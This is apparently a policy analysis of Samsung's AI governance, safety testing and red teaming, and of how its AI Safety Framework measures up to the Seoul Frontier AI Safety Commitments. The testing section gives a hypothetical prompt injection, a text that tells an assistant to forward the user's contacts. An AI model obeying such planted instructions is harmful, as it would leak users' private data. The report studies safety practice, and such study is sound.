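- planning AI strategy and the rules for AI governance, together with the AI Strategy Groups in the Businesses
- checking that the Businesses put those plans into practice
- following new regulations and standards around the world
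- running a joint risk management system with the Compliance Team
- running the AI Strategy Committee

The team also manages the AI Safety Framework and sits on the AI Governance Council, so it is involved at almost every stage, from the first plan for an AI product to the meeting where the CEO hears about a problem with it.

There are good reasons to combine these roles. A team that helps plan products knows what the Businesses intend to build, has regular access to a CEO, and can raise safety concerns early, when changes are easy to make. A separate ethics office might learn of a feature only weeks before launch and have little influence over it.

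The drawback is a conflict of interest. If the team recommended an AI assistant as the main feature of next year's phone and testers then found a serious weakness in it, the team would have to help judge a problem with its own plan. Whoever runs a committee also usually prepares its agenda and papers, which affects how much the chair hears about a problem and how serious it sounds.

The head of Samsung's Global CS Center, which is mainly responsible for quality and customer satisfaction, is the secretary of the Quality Innovation Committee. A specialist in finding faults therefore prepares that committee's meetings, whereas a strategy department does the equivalent work for AI.

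There is no public evidence that the AI Strategy Team has played down a safety problem, but the structure creates that risk. Samsung could reduce it by letting the Compliance Team or Samsung Research put items directly on the committee's agenda. Samsung may already allow this, but it doesn't publish the committee's rules.

### The Compliance Team

Of the council's members, the Compliance Team has the clearest route to the board that bypasses the AI Strategy Team. Its head, the Chief Compliance Officer, attends every meeting of the board and its Management Committee and reports major issues to the board. Both CEOs are directors, so the officer also has regular access to them. Samsung doesn't describe a separate reporting line from the team to either CEO.

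The team's ordinary work is legal compliance. Samsung's *Principles of Compliance and Ethics* divides the programme into prevention, which includes training and advice; monitoring, which includes audits and whistleblowing channels; and response, which includes action against people who break the rules. The team inspects legal risks and reports the results to the board at least once a year.

It is unclear how much of this work concerns AI. Samsung says the main risk areas covered by the team's computer system are corruption, fair trade, intellectual property, personal data, human rights and labour, and environmental safety. AI is not a separate area, though a leak of personal data by an AI model would clearly fall under personal data.

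In the Korean report, Samsung lists nine subjects for the team's main inspections in 2025, including online shops, patent applications, internal systems that hold personal data, and export controls. None of them is AI development. The team checked the online shops for "dark patterns", designs that trick customers into choices they didn't intend, and it could inspect an AI feature in much the same way.

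The whistleblowing channel may be the most useful part of the system for a worried engineer. Employees and outsiders can report suspected violations anonymously at any hour, and Samsung promises to protect them from retaliation. The Compliance Team investigates, and penalties range from a warning to dismissal. Samsung counted 1,452 compliance reports but doesn't say whether any concerned AI. It also doesn't say whether a breach of the AI principles counts as a violation when no law has been broken.

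Samsung's anti-corruption procedure requires the Compliance Team's approval when the company registers a new business partner or signs a contract. Samsung does not describe the team as having a similar power to approve or refuse AI models.

### The Samsung Compliance Committee

The Samsung Compliance Committee is a body outside the company, separate from the similarly named Compliance Team. It monitors eight companies in the Samsung group, including Samsung Electronics and Samsung SDS. It began work in February 2020 to eliminate illegal conduct by executives and employees, including the chief executives of the main affiliates, according to Asia Economy's *External Sponsorships, Internal Transactions Monitoring, and Merger Issues Must Also Be Reported*.

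The Samsung Compliance Committee's main concerns have been corporate conduct and control. From the start, the companies it oversees had to report external sponsorships, transactions within the group and mergers to it. Park and Lee reported in *New Samsung Compliance Committee Chair Lee Chan-hee* that Lee Chan-hee, who took over as chair for the second term, promised recommendations on proper corporate governance. He also wanted to prevent human rights violations as Samsung abandoned its no-union policy.

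The committee meets monthly and holds extra meetings when needed. It runs its own channel for reporting compliance violations, which employees can use if they distrust the company's internal system. In 2025, members visited affiliates' sites in Eastern Europe and held compliance workshops.

Samsung's examples of what the committee reviews at its meetings are sponsorship money and transactions within the group. It doesn't mention AI among them.

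The committee's formal role is to issue recommendations and opinions. Samsung says it draws up action plans in response and "faithfully implements" them. It does not describe any power for the committee to order a change to a product, delay a launch or punish an executive. The committee could recommend that Samsung name the chair of the AI Strategy Committee or report AI issues to independent directors on a fixed schedule, but the company would decide whether to follow that advice.

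## How does Samsung test its AI models for safety?

Samsung tests its AI models with public safety benchmarks and simulated attacks. Samsung's *AI Safety Framework*, the fullest public account of the procedure, divides the work into two processes, one for the data and documents behind a model and one for tests of the model itself. The framework gives the order of the steps and mentions some of the reports that testers write, but it doesn't include test results or passing scores.

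It is also unclear which models go through these steps. Samsung wrote the framework for on-device AI, yet promises in it that "each AI model" undergoes a safety assessment. In its 2026 sustainability report, Samsung calls the verification process a company-wide standard but applies the framework as a whole to "various on-device products". A Gauss model on a phone clearly falls under the framework, but the large Gauss models on servers, or a Google model that Samsung ships on its phones, may not.

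### Data and model governance

Samsung divides the acquisition of data into four steps:

1. Employees plan and validate a specification of the data, which includes identifying its characteristics and assessing its risks and quality.
2. They closely monitor the acquisition itself.
3. They verify the data and keep records of information about it.
4. They register the data, and from then on use a data card to keep track of it.

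Suppose a team wants to use recorded customer calls to train a model that summarises phone conversations. At the first step, the team should notice that the recordings contain names, addresses and perhaps card numbers, and it can then remove these or look for other data. Catching this early matters because developers can't easily remove one recording's influence from a trained model. Samsung doesn't say who carries out each step or who can reject a dataset.

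Samsung uses a model card and an evaluation to identify a model's risks. It also keeps a "safety principle checklist" and assesses the model against its three ethics principles. The checklist's questions are not public, so it is unclear whether it overlaps with the self-diagnosis checklist that employees use to look for biased data.

Model cards are especially useful in a company where one unit builds a model and another sells it. If Samsung Research had tested a Gauss model only in Korean and English, the card would be the obvious place to record that, since an engineer in the phone business would need to know before using the model in a feature for Brazil.

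### The four phases of testing

The second process, evaluation and red teaming, builds on the security checks that Samsung already used in product development. It has four phases:

| Phase | Who acts | Main work | What results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Internal reviewers with the developers of the model and the system | Identify possible threats; set goals, scope and resources | Evaluation plan |
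| Analysis and design | Not stated | Assess the model's risks; choose benchmarks and reference models; design hostile tests | Safety requirements and test designs |
| Evaluation and testing | Testers, with feedback from the development teams | Run the benchmarks; compare the model with the reference models; attack it by hand and with automated tools | Interim reports |
| Operation and maintenance | Evaluation team and development team | Choose and apply a fix; plan a reassessment | Final validation reports and reassessment plan |

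Samsung explicitly mentions the interim and final reports. The work it describes implies the other documents, but Samsung may keep them in some other form.

In the planning phase, the reviewers and developers work out "threat models", descriptions of who might attack a system and how. For an assistant that reads a user's messages, one threat would be a stranger who sends a text containing hidden instructions. In the next phase, the Red Team would simulate that attack, for example with a message that tells the assistant to forward the user's contacts.

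The Red Team attacks the model in an isolated environment so that its tests don't interfere with the production system. Samsung doesn't say how closely this environment resembles the finished product. The resemblance needs to be close because a model can behave differently once it has access to real apps and accounts.

Developers take part in most of the process. They help plan the tests, comment on the interim reports and choose the fix. They know the system best and can point out a test that makes no sense. But they also have a product to finish, and they can dispute a test before the final report if they don't like the result. Samsung says the feedback is meant to correct "misalignments in the testing goals and results", which could cover both honest corrections and pressure to soften a finding.

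Samsung's two examples of a fix are retraining the model and choosing a safer one to deploy. The evaluation team plans a reassessment to check that the fix worked. This is one of the better features of the process, since retraining often fixes one failure and causes another. But repeating only the failed tests would miss the new failure, and Samsung doesn't say how much the team retests. It also doesn't set a deadline for the fix or say who could overrule the testers.

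The framework also provides for "periodical" evaluation throughout a model's life, without giving an interval. Repeated testing matters because attackers invent new methods after a phone goes on sale.

### Comparison with reference models

Samsung judges a model partly by comparing it with others. It doesn't name those models or the benchmarks it uses, and it doesn't say what result would be unacceptable.

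In a hypothetical test, a Samsung model gives harmful answers to 4% of 1,000 prompts designed to draw them out, and the reference model does so for 6%. The testers can truthfully report that Samsung's model did better. But Samsung hasn't stated a limit for harmful answers, so an outsider can't tell whether 4% is acceptable.

The same model could look bad against a different reference. If the testers had picked one that failed on 1% of the prompts, Samsung's failure rate would be four times the reference's. With only 100 prompts, the result would be four harmful answers against six, a gap that could easily be chance. The percentage also doesn't show how bad the answers were, because 40 rude jokes and 40 instructions for making poison both count as 4%.

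A reference is still useful because some benchmarks are much harder than others, and a score of 4% means little without other models' scores on the same questions. A fixed limit also has a weakness, since developers can train a model to pass one particular test. Samsung could use both, for instance by requiring a model to beat its reference, stay below a set overall rate and never reveal personal data in the test. The company may have internal limits of this kind, but it doesn't mention any in the framework.

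### The risks Samsung tests for

Samsung lists six generative AI risks on its website, and they are the same six as in its 2024 policy. It doesn't define them, so the examples here are only illustrations:

- inducing a model to malfunction, for instance with text that makes it ignore its instructions
- misuse of what it generates, such as a convincing fraudulent email
- leaks of personal information
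- harmful content, such as abuse
- bias
- dangerous information, such as a recipe for poison

Samsung says in the framework that its benchmarks measure toxicity, bias, truthfulness and overall reliability. Truthfulness is a useful addition to the list of six, because most phone users are more likely to get a summary with the wrong meeting time than instructions for making poison.

Samsung's list of what it tests for doesn't include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or a model that escapes human control or deceives its developers. This omission matters because the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung signed in Seoul, concern severe risks. "Dangerous information", which is on the list, might include instructions for weapons, and Samsung presents the list as examples, so its testers may also look for other risks.

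Testing for the severe risks would take different methods, though, and Samsung doesn't describe any. For weapons, testers need to find out whether a model gives a novice practical help that the novice couldn't easily find elsewhere. Loss of control depends on what an AI agent does over many steps, so a benchmark that scores single answers would largely miss it.

A reasonable defence of this is that a model small enough for a phone can do far less than the systems that worry most researchers in this area. The defence is weaker for the larger Gauss models on servers. It is also weaker for agents, because an agent with access to a user's apps doesn't have to be very capable to send a private photo to the wrong person.

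### Changes in wording since 2024

Samsung has changed how it describes both the model cards and the AI Red Team:

| Document | Model and data cards | AI Red Team |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy, 2024 | Samsung monitors the writing of cards | The team carries out safety verification and risk mitigation |
| AI Safety Framework, February 2025 | Samsung uses cards to track data and identify a model's risks | Red teaming is part of testing, alongside benchmarks |
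| Website, June 2026 | Samsung provides guidelines for preparing cards | The team is part of the company's risk mitigation |
| Sustainability report, 2026 | Samsung monitors the creation of cards | The team's work is listed alongside AI safety inspections |

Monitoring means that somebody checks whether developers have written the cards, while guidelines alone leave it to the developers. The website's wording could therefore suggest that Samsung has dropped a check. The older wording was not a translation error, because the Korean version of the 2024 policy also uses "monitoring" (작성 모니터링, "monitoring of writing").

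But the change probably means little. Under the 2024 heading about monitoring, Samsung described only standard forms and guidelines, and it has kept nearly the same paragraph under the new heading. Most likely, someone corrected the heading to match the text. Samsung still promises monitoring in its 2026 sustainability report. It doesn't say in any of these documents who does the monitoring or what happens to a model without a card.

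The change in how Samsung describes its Red Team matters more. The team existed by November 2023, when its job was handling security and privacy issues, according to *Introducing Samsung Gauss generative AI model at Samsung AI Forum 2023*. In the 2024 policy, its job covered all six generative AI risks. On its 2026 website, Samsung says "AI safety diagnostic processes" evaluate those risks, and it mentions the Red Team only as an example of what it does to reduce them.

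This fits the framework, in which benchmarks and red teaming are separate kinds of test. It also means readers can no longer assume the Red Team examines every risk on the list. Samsung might test for bias with benchmarks alone, for example. In the framework, Samsung commits to assessing every model for safety, but not to having the Red Team attack every model.

### The AI Red Team's place and size

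Samsung doesn't disclose how many people work on the AI Red Team, who leads it or which department it belongs to. The framework also mentions an "evaluation team" and an "operational team", and either could include the Red Team's members.

Samsung Research is the unit most likely to run the Red Team. It had a Security & Privacy Team in 2024, and Asia Business Daily reported that the team's executive director, Kim Tae-su, spoke at Samsung's security forum that year. The Red Team originally worked on security and privacy, and the testing process grew out of Samsung's security checks. This evidence is circumstantial, though. The Red Team could instead be run by the AI Strategy Team, which manages the framework, or draw its members from several departments.

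The team's place in the company affects its independence. If it is part of Samsung Research, the people who attack Gauss ultimately have the same boss as the people who build it. The team's size limits how much it can test, since a handful of specialists couldn't thoroughly attack every model for phones, televisions and appliances before each launch.

### Does shrinking a model weaken its safeguards?

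Developers usually have to shrink a language model before it will run well on a phone. The main method is quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. In Samsung's *The Technologies Bringing Cloud-Level Intelligence to On-Device AI* (2025), MyungJoo Ham of Samsung Research's AI Center compared it to compressing a photo and gave the example of converting 32-bit calculations to 8-bit or even 4-bit ones. He also said Samsung Research could run a model with 30 billion parameters, typically more than 16 gigabytes, in less than 3 gigabytes of memory.

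Ham said his colleagues limit the damage from compression by measuring the model's performance afterward, retraining it until its outputs stay close to the original's, and keeping the most important numbers at higher precision. He discussed speed and accuracy but not safeguards, and an accurate model isn't necessarily safe. The interview was for a general audience, so his colleagues may well check safeguards too.

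Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, tested this at Seoul National University and LG Electronics. They compressed four open models to 4 bits and measured two things. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. SafetyBench is a safety benchmark on which higher is better. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version of the model | Perplexity | SafetyBench score |
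|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.14 | 50.3 |
| After fine-tuning, uncompressed | 7.23 | 62.6 |
| 4-bit, with the common method GPTQ | 60.80 | 36.6 |
| 4-bit, keeping outputs close to the original's | 8.37 | 57.2 |
| 4-bit, with Wee and colleagues' own method | 8.41 | 60.1 |

The fall from 62.6 to 36.6 is weak evidence about safety in particular, because perplexity also rose more than eightfold. This version had become bad at language in general and was too poor to release. The fourth row is more informative, because that version handled language almost as well as the original but still lost 5.4 points on safety. Across the four models, this kind of compression lowered safety scores by 2.0 to 5.4 points.

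Wee and colleagues reduced the loss to between 0.3 and 2.6 points. Their method makes the compressed model's answers more like those of the fine-tuned model and less like those of the version before fine-tuning, concentrating on the words where those two models disagree most. It needed only 128 samples of ordinary text and no safety data. Samsung's approach, as Ham described it, resembles the first part of this method, which makes the compressed model's answers more like the fine-tuned model's.

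*Q-resafe* (2025) reports that models compressed to 4 bits are more vulnerable to safety risks than those compressed to 8 bits, and proposes repairing only the weights that matter most for safety.

Results in Korean are mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) includes tests on the Korean part of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. Compression with GPTQ raised the share of unsafe answers from Google's Gemma 7B from 40.8% to 46.6%. Another compression method, AWQ, lowered the share for Llama 3.1 8B from 26.3% to 22.4%. This drop was smaller than the standard deviation, so it may be noise. Llama's share of safe answers also fell, from 15.2% to 9.6%, because more of its answers were invalid.

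One compressed version of Gemma gave no unsafe answers, because 99.7% of its answers were invalid. A low rate of unsafe answers can therefore mean a model is broken, so testers also need to check that it still gives useful answers.

According to *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, compressed language models lose their safeguards more easily than uncompressed ones when fine-tuned. Samsung adapts models for particular phone features, so the order in which it compresses, adapts and tests them could affect safety.

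Testers should examine the compressed model that customers will get. Prasad and Pal (2026) complain in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* that safety evaluations usually treat compression as a fixed technical detail. Samsung doesn't say in its framework whether it tests a model before compression, after it, or both. Testers may also have several compressed versions to examine, since Ham said that a general approach to compression doesn't work well across devices with different memory and processors. The uncompressed original would be a good baseline, because comparing the two would directly show any loss of safety from compression.

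### Samsung's research on safety filters

Developers can supplement a model's own training with a guardrail, a filter that checks requests or answers for harmful content. A guardrail is often a second language model, which takes up scarce memory on a phone.

In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) at Samsung R&D Institute UK describe a guardrail that reuses what the chat model has already computed about a text. It adds small components, called low-rank adapters, to judge whether the text is harmful. The chat model skips the adapters when it writes an answer, so the guardrail doesn't make its answers worse. The researchers report that LoRA-Guard outperformed existing guardrails with 100 to 1,000 times fewer guardrail parameters.

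Staff at Samsung's research institute in Bengaluru have since worked on similar guardrails with the SRM Institute of Science & Technology. *Efficient LoRA-Based Guardrail Models for Safe LLM Deployment on Consumer GPUs* (Ahamed, Ravindra et al., 2026) describes guardrails meant to run on consumer graphics cards, which have more memory and power than a phone.

Researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm studied a different approach in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026). They put a "soft prompt", a short sequence of learned numbers, before the user's text to steer the model towards safe answers. This adds less than 1% to memory use, and it balanced safety and usefulness better than low-rank adapters did. The result doesn't count against LoRA-Guard, because its adapters detect harmful text and don't change the chat model's answers.

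These papers show that Samsung employees know about the problem and have worked on solutions, but they are not evidence that any Galaxy phone contains LoRA-Guard or that Samsung's testers use it.

### Do outsiders test the models?

The people Samsung mentions in its framework all appear to work for the company. Outsiders make the public benchmarks and perhaps some of the reference models, but Samsung's staff run the tests and write the reports. Apart from the certificates for appliances, Samsung doesn't describe any outside assessment of its AI models.

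In January 2026, Shin Baik, the head of Samsung's AI Platform Center, spoke of shared security research with partners such as Google and Microsoft, according to Daily Excelsior's *Samsung to focus on hybrid AI, open collaborations, Knox security*. This cooperation concerns security in general, which is different from letting Google or Microsoft test a Gauss model by attacking it.

Outside researchers can report security vulnerabilities in finished products through the Samsung Security Reporting Portal. These presumably include tricks that make an assistant reveal personal data, but it is less clear whether they include tricks that make it write something racist.

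In August 2026, Samsung joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by Nvidia. The alliance started on 27 July with 37 companies and grew to about 120 within ten days. Its members plan to look for vulnerabilities before attackers find them, develop open security technology together and share information about threats and incidents, as 박준호 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 엔비디아 주도 글로벌 AI 보안 연합체 합류*. Samsung had already decided to join Project Glasswing, a similar effort led by Anthropic.

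If another alliance member discovered a new way to hijack an AI agent, Samsung's AI Red Team could try the same attack on a Galaxy phone before criminals did. The alliance's work covers user authentication, permissions and control of a system while it runs, all of which matter for agents that act on a user's behalf. It has much less to do with bias or untruthful answers, and 박준호 doesn't mention any plan for members to test each other's models. The alliance is also writing a shared guideline called SAFE, which might eventually give outsiders a standard to compare Samsung's tests with. In August 2026, the alliance was still collecting comments on the guideline.

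## Does Samsung's AI Safety Framework meet the commitments it signed in Seoul?

Samsung's AI Safety Framework only partly meets the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Samsung published it roughly on schedule, and the tests it describes cover some of what the signatories agreed to do. But Samsung doesn't say in the framework how much risk would be too much, or promise to hold back a dangerous model. These omissions may be justified, because the commitments apply only to highly capable "frontier" models and Samsung may not have one.

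### Two documents in two days

Samsung joined two agreements on consecutive days in May 2024. Both are voluntary, and neither includes a penalty for breaking it.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came first. The UK and South Korea announced them on 21 May, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, and the UK government named Samsung Electronics among the 16 original signatories. Four more companies joined later.

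*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, commits each signatory to setting thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable. In the extreme case, the signatory would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below those thresholds. Each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

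The Seoul AI Business Pledge followed on 22 May at a side event, the Global AI Forum. Fourteen companies made the pledge, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). Cisco joined that August. Eight companies, including Samsung, Google, OpenAI and Naver, were original signatories to both agreements.

The pledge is broader and much less demanding. In the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, companies promise to have internal policies for AI risk, work on ways to label AI-generated content, collaborate with start-ups, train professionals and offer services for socially vulnerable people. They don't promise to set thresholds, publish a safety framework or hold back a model, so a company could keep the pledge without deciding what it would refuse to release.

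In the pledge, the companies "recognize" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with a United Nations resolution and an international code of conduct, and say they will work towards responsible AI "in line with these initiatives". That wording is too general to replace the commitments themselves.

### Which promise does Samsung say it kept?

On its AI ethics page, last updated on 26 June 2026, Samsung says it joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge in May 2024 and "fulfilled its commitments" under it in February 2025, "including the announcement of its AI Safety Framework". Samsung doesn't mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and it doesn't mention either agreement in the framework.

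This is odd, because the commitments, unlike the pledge, included publishing a framework. The timing also fits the commitments, since Samsung announced its framework in the month of the Paris summit, which was their deadline, and the pledge has no deadline.

The claim is doubtful even for the pledge. The framework does match the companies' promises to have policies for finding vulnerabilities and for using internal evaluation results when developing models. But the companies also promised to monitor and respond to AI safety incidents, which the framework hardly covers. Other promises, such as continued investment in AI models and talent, have no end date, so Samsung can't have finished them in nine months.

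The simplest explanation is that whoever wrote Samsung's page confused the two agreements, which came a day apart in the same city. Or Samsung may prefer to mention the pledge because it better suits a maker of consumer products. Either way, someone who relies on the page would judge the framework against the less demanding document and wouldn't learn that Samsung had agreed to stop work on a model in extreme circumstances.

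### The commitments one by one

The Seoul commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs and a general promise to publish a framework. The fourth paragraph contains both a process and a promise to stop, so the table splits it in two. The results are based only on the text of Samsung's framework, and Samsung may do more internally than the text describes.

| Commitment | What signatories promised | What the framework contains | Result |
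|---|---|---|---|
| General promise | Publish a framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France | Samsung published it in February 2025, but it mostly concerns ordinary risks such as toxicity and bias | Partly met |
| I. Risk assessment | Assess risks throughout the life cycle, including before deployment | A safety assessment for each model and "periodical" evaluation during its life | Partly met |
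| II. Thresholds | Define intolerable risk, explain the choice and monitor how close models come | No thresholds | Absent |
| III. Mitigations | Explain how to keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights | Retraining or choosing a safer model; security for data but nothing on weights | Partly met |
| IV. Process at a threshold | Follow an explicit process if a model reaches a threshold | Only a general process for fixing and retesting vulnerabilities | Absent |
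| IV. Promise to stop | Not develop or deploy a model if mitigations can't keep risks below the thresholds | No such promise | Absent |
| V. Continued improvement | Keep investing in the ability to assess and reduce risks | Updates to processes when laws and regulations require them | Partly met |
| VI. Roles and resources | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | The AI Strategy Team and an operational team; nothing on staff or budget | Partly met |
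| VII. Public transparency | Report publicly on how the company carries out I to VI | A description of the process, without results | Partly met |
| VIII. Outsiders | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part | Nothing | Absent |

Samsung fully meets none of the ten and partly meets six. Some of these judgments were close, and some gaps matter much more than others.

Samsung does best on **risk assessment**. It promises to assess every model and to keep evaluating it, and a generous reader could call this commitment met. But the framework leaves out severe risks, including models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could get around human oversight. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives both as examples of risks to manage at the national level. Signatories also agreed to consider the results of external evaluations where appropriate,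 and Samsung doesn't say whether it does.

**Thresholds** are the most serious gap, because the third and fourth commitments depend on them. A company can't show that it keeps risk below a limit if it hasn't set one. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons of mass destruction. Testers can check a model against that description, and Anthropic has said in advance that a model that meets it must have stronger safeguards.

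Samsung could write thresholds that suit its own business. The signatories agreed that a threshold could depend on the context in which a company deploys a model, as well as on the model's abilities. Samsung might, for instance, deem it intolerable if an attacker could make the AI agent on millions of Galaxy phones send money without the owners' approval. The closest it has come to publishing a threshold is a promise in its ethics principles to prevent risks in proportion to their levels, which it doesn't define.

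**The promise to stop** is the firmest part of the commitments, and Samsung's closest equivalent is very weak. One of its examples of a fix is "selecting a more safe model to deploy", which implies that Samsung might drop a model. But Samsung doesn't say what developers must do if no fix works and there is no safer model, or mention any circumstances in which it would stop developing a model.

The framework's mitigations have a similar weakness. Retraining a model is a real mitigation, but the framework doesn't cover the security of unreleased weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copied the weights of a large Gauss model could run it on other machines and remove its safeguards. Samsung may well protect these weights, as it does other company secrets, but it committed in Seoul to explain how it does so.

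Samsung might rate higher on **continued improvement** if its whole AI ethics page counted. On that page, Samsung says it takes part in international work on AI standards, which signatories promised to contribute to. In the framework, it promises only to keep up with the law.

The commitment to **public transparency** lets signatories withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, if the harm from publishing them would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. This exception could justify keeping a successful attack on Bixby secret, but it probably wouldn't justify withholding the number of models Samsung has tested. Signatories should also share details they can't publish with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. Samsung may have done this privately, so outsiders can't judge whether it has met this part of the commitment.

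**The role of outsiders** would be the easiest gap to close. The words "if at all" mean that a company can meet this commitment without involving outsiders. Samsung could meet it with one sentence stating that its own staff carry out all the tests.

The signatories also affirmed a list of good practices, and Samsung's record on these is again mixed. Samsung tests its own models by attacking them, but the list includes both internal and external red teaming for "severe and novel threats". It has a portal where outsiders can report security vulnerabilities, and its decision in August 2026 to join an AI security alliance fits the promise to work towards sharing information. Signatories said they would publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Samsung already uses model cards internally, so it could do this by publishing a short version of each card.

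### Does Samsung have a frontier model?

The commitments, as AGORA reproduces them, apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories defined as general-purpose models or systems that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced models. If Samsung has no such model, most of the gaps in the table are not broken promises, because the thresholds would have nothing to apply to.

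Samsung doesn't make this argument in its framework or on its AI ethics page, but it is Samsung's best available defence, and what outsiders know about Gauss supports it. The newest Gauss models that seem intended for phones have only a few billion parameters. When Samsung launched Gauss2, it compared the larger versions with leading open-source models, not with the best models overall. In June 2026 it let employees in the DX Division use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which Nam described as the world's top three generative AI services. Samsung would have had less reason to do that if its own models matched those three.

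The definition covers systems as well as models, which slightly weakens the defence. Some Galaxy AI features send requests to Google's models in the cloud, and a feature built on one of Google's best models might count as a frontier system. However, the signatories made promises about "their" models and systems, and Google also signed the commitments and has its own framework. Samsung can reasonably leave most of the testing of Gemini to Google, but not all the testing of what Samsung builds around it, such as a feature that gives the model access to a user's messages.

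Samsung's decision to sign is harder to reconcile with the defence, because the definition was in the text and Gauss was mainly a tool for Samsung's own staff in May 2024. Samsung may have expected to build a frontier model later, or it may have wanted to support the summit's general aims. Executive Chairman Lee Jae-yong's speech on the day of the signing suggests the second explanation. He promised that Samsung would join international efforts to make AI safe, innovative and inclusive, according to Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit*. Those were the summit's themes, and they barely address severe risks.

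The signatories agreed to publish frameworks, with no express exception for a company without a frontier model. They also agreed to monitor how close their models come to the thresholds, which are most useful before a model reaches them. This weakens the argument that a company without a frontier model has nothing to demonstrate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has drafted an example called "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI". Samsung could have published a similar short document stating that no Gauss model was at the frontier, which test results would change that assessment and what stricter checks would then apply.

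The defence is weakest on the framework's scope. Samsung wrote the framework for on-device AI, but much of its AI runs on servers. Samsung's *Your Privacy, Secured* explains that Galaxy owners can turn off online processing for AI features. Some of those features therefore normally use servers. Two of the three Gauss2 models also run in the cloud.

The framework therefore covers the models least likely to reach the frontier and leaves out Samsung's largest models, apart from a promise to assess "each AI model". Having no frontier model would be a good reason not to write detailed rules on biological weapons for phone features such as email summaries. But it doesn't explain Samsung's silence about its largest models, because readers need to know about those to judge whether any of them is a frontier model.

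### How do independent reviewers treat Samsung?

METR places Samsung between the companies that published a framework for severe risks and those that published nothing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies, but not Samsung's. A footnote mentioned Samsung and IBM as companies that had published "similar documents" in response to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. METR therefore linked Samsung's framework to the commitments, although Samsung's own AI ethics page does not.

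METR's index of company policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is more precise. In December 2025 it listed the same twelve policies, followed by six signatories that had not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung were on neither list. METR wrote that IBM had summarised its existing practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". It wrote only that Samsung "has published an on-device AI Safety Framework", and didn't say whether that was enough.

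A company didn't need a perfect policy to be among the twelve. In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR looked for nine elements in each policy. These are its results for the elements closest to Samsung's main gaps:

| Element | Policies that include it | Policies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
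| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |

Like Samsung, Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, lacks all three. METR still included it, while noting that its framework concentrates on risks to corporate users. So missing thresholds alone can't explain why METR left Samsung out. More likely, METR left it out because it was comparing policies for state-of-the-art models, and Samsung's framework is about models on devices.

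Naver is perhaps the fairest comparison because it is the only other Korean company among the original signatories. METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's framework either, but the framework covers loss of control and misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons, and includes conditions for halting deployment. So a Korean company could publish a framework on severe risks before solving every measurement problem.

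*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to publish a safety framework, compared with six on METR's list. It doesn't name Samsung in that count, but the total reaches eight only if IBM and Samsung are added to METR's six. If the two counts rest on the same information, which seems likely, the paper is stricter than METR and doesn't accept Samsung's document as a safety framework.

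The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the signatories in February 2025, just after the deadline. It found that ten of the original 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of their promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. In its press release, the group named Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among the ten but didn't give Samsung's grade.

The frameworks that reviewers do accept are often weak, which makes Samsung's gaps look less unusual. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve frontier developers and found that a company adopting the best existing practice in every area would reach only 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Vague wording also made it difficult to tell whether a company had kept its promises. Samsung's framework is vague too, but its larger problem is that it omits most of what a frontier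 safety framework should cover.

### Has Samsung revised the framework?

There is no public sign that Samsung has revised the framework since February 2025. As of June 2026, the company still refers to the February 2025 announcement on its AI ethics page and mentions no later version.

It is hard to be certain whether the framework meets the Seoul commitments, because it has no date or version number. Samsung could replace the file with a slightly different one and few readers would notice. Other developers number their versions, which makes changes easier to follow. By December 2025, Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2, OpenAI's at version 2 and Google DeepMind's at version 3.0. The Seoul signatories agreed to explain changes in their approach through public updates, and Samsung could do that easily by adding a version number and a short list of changes.

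Samsung has had reasons to revise the framework. The company has developed newer Gauss models, let its staff use several outside models, and is testing an agent that may draw on information from a user's apps. A major Korean law on AI has also taken effect since Samsung published the framework, which makes the AI Strategy Team responsible for updating processes when laws change. The team may have updated internal procedures without changing the public text.

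### Korea's AI Basic Act

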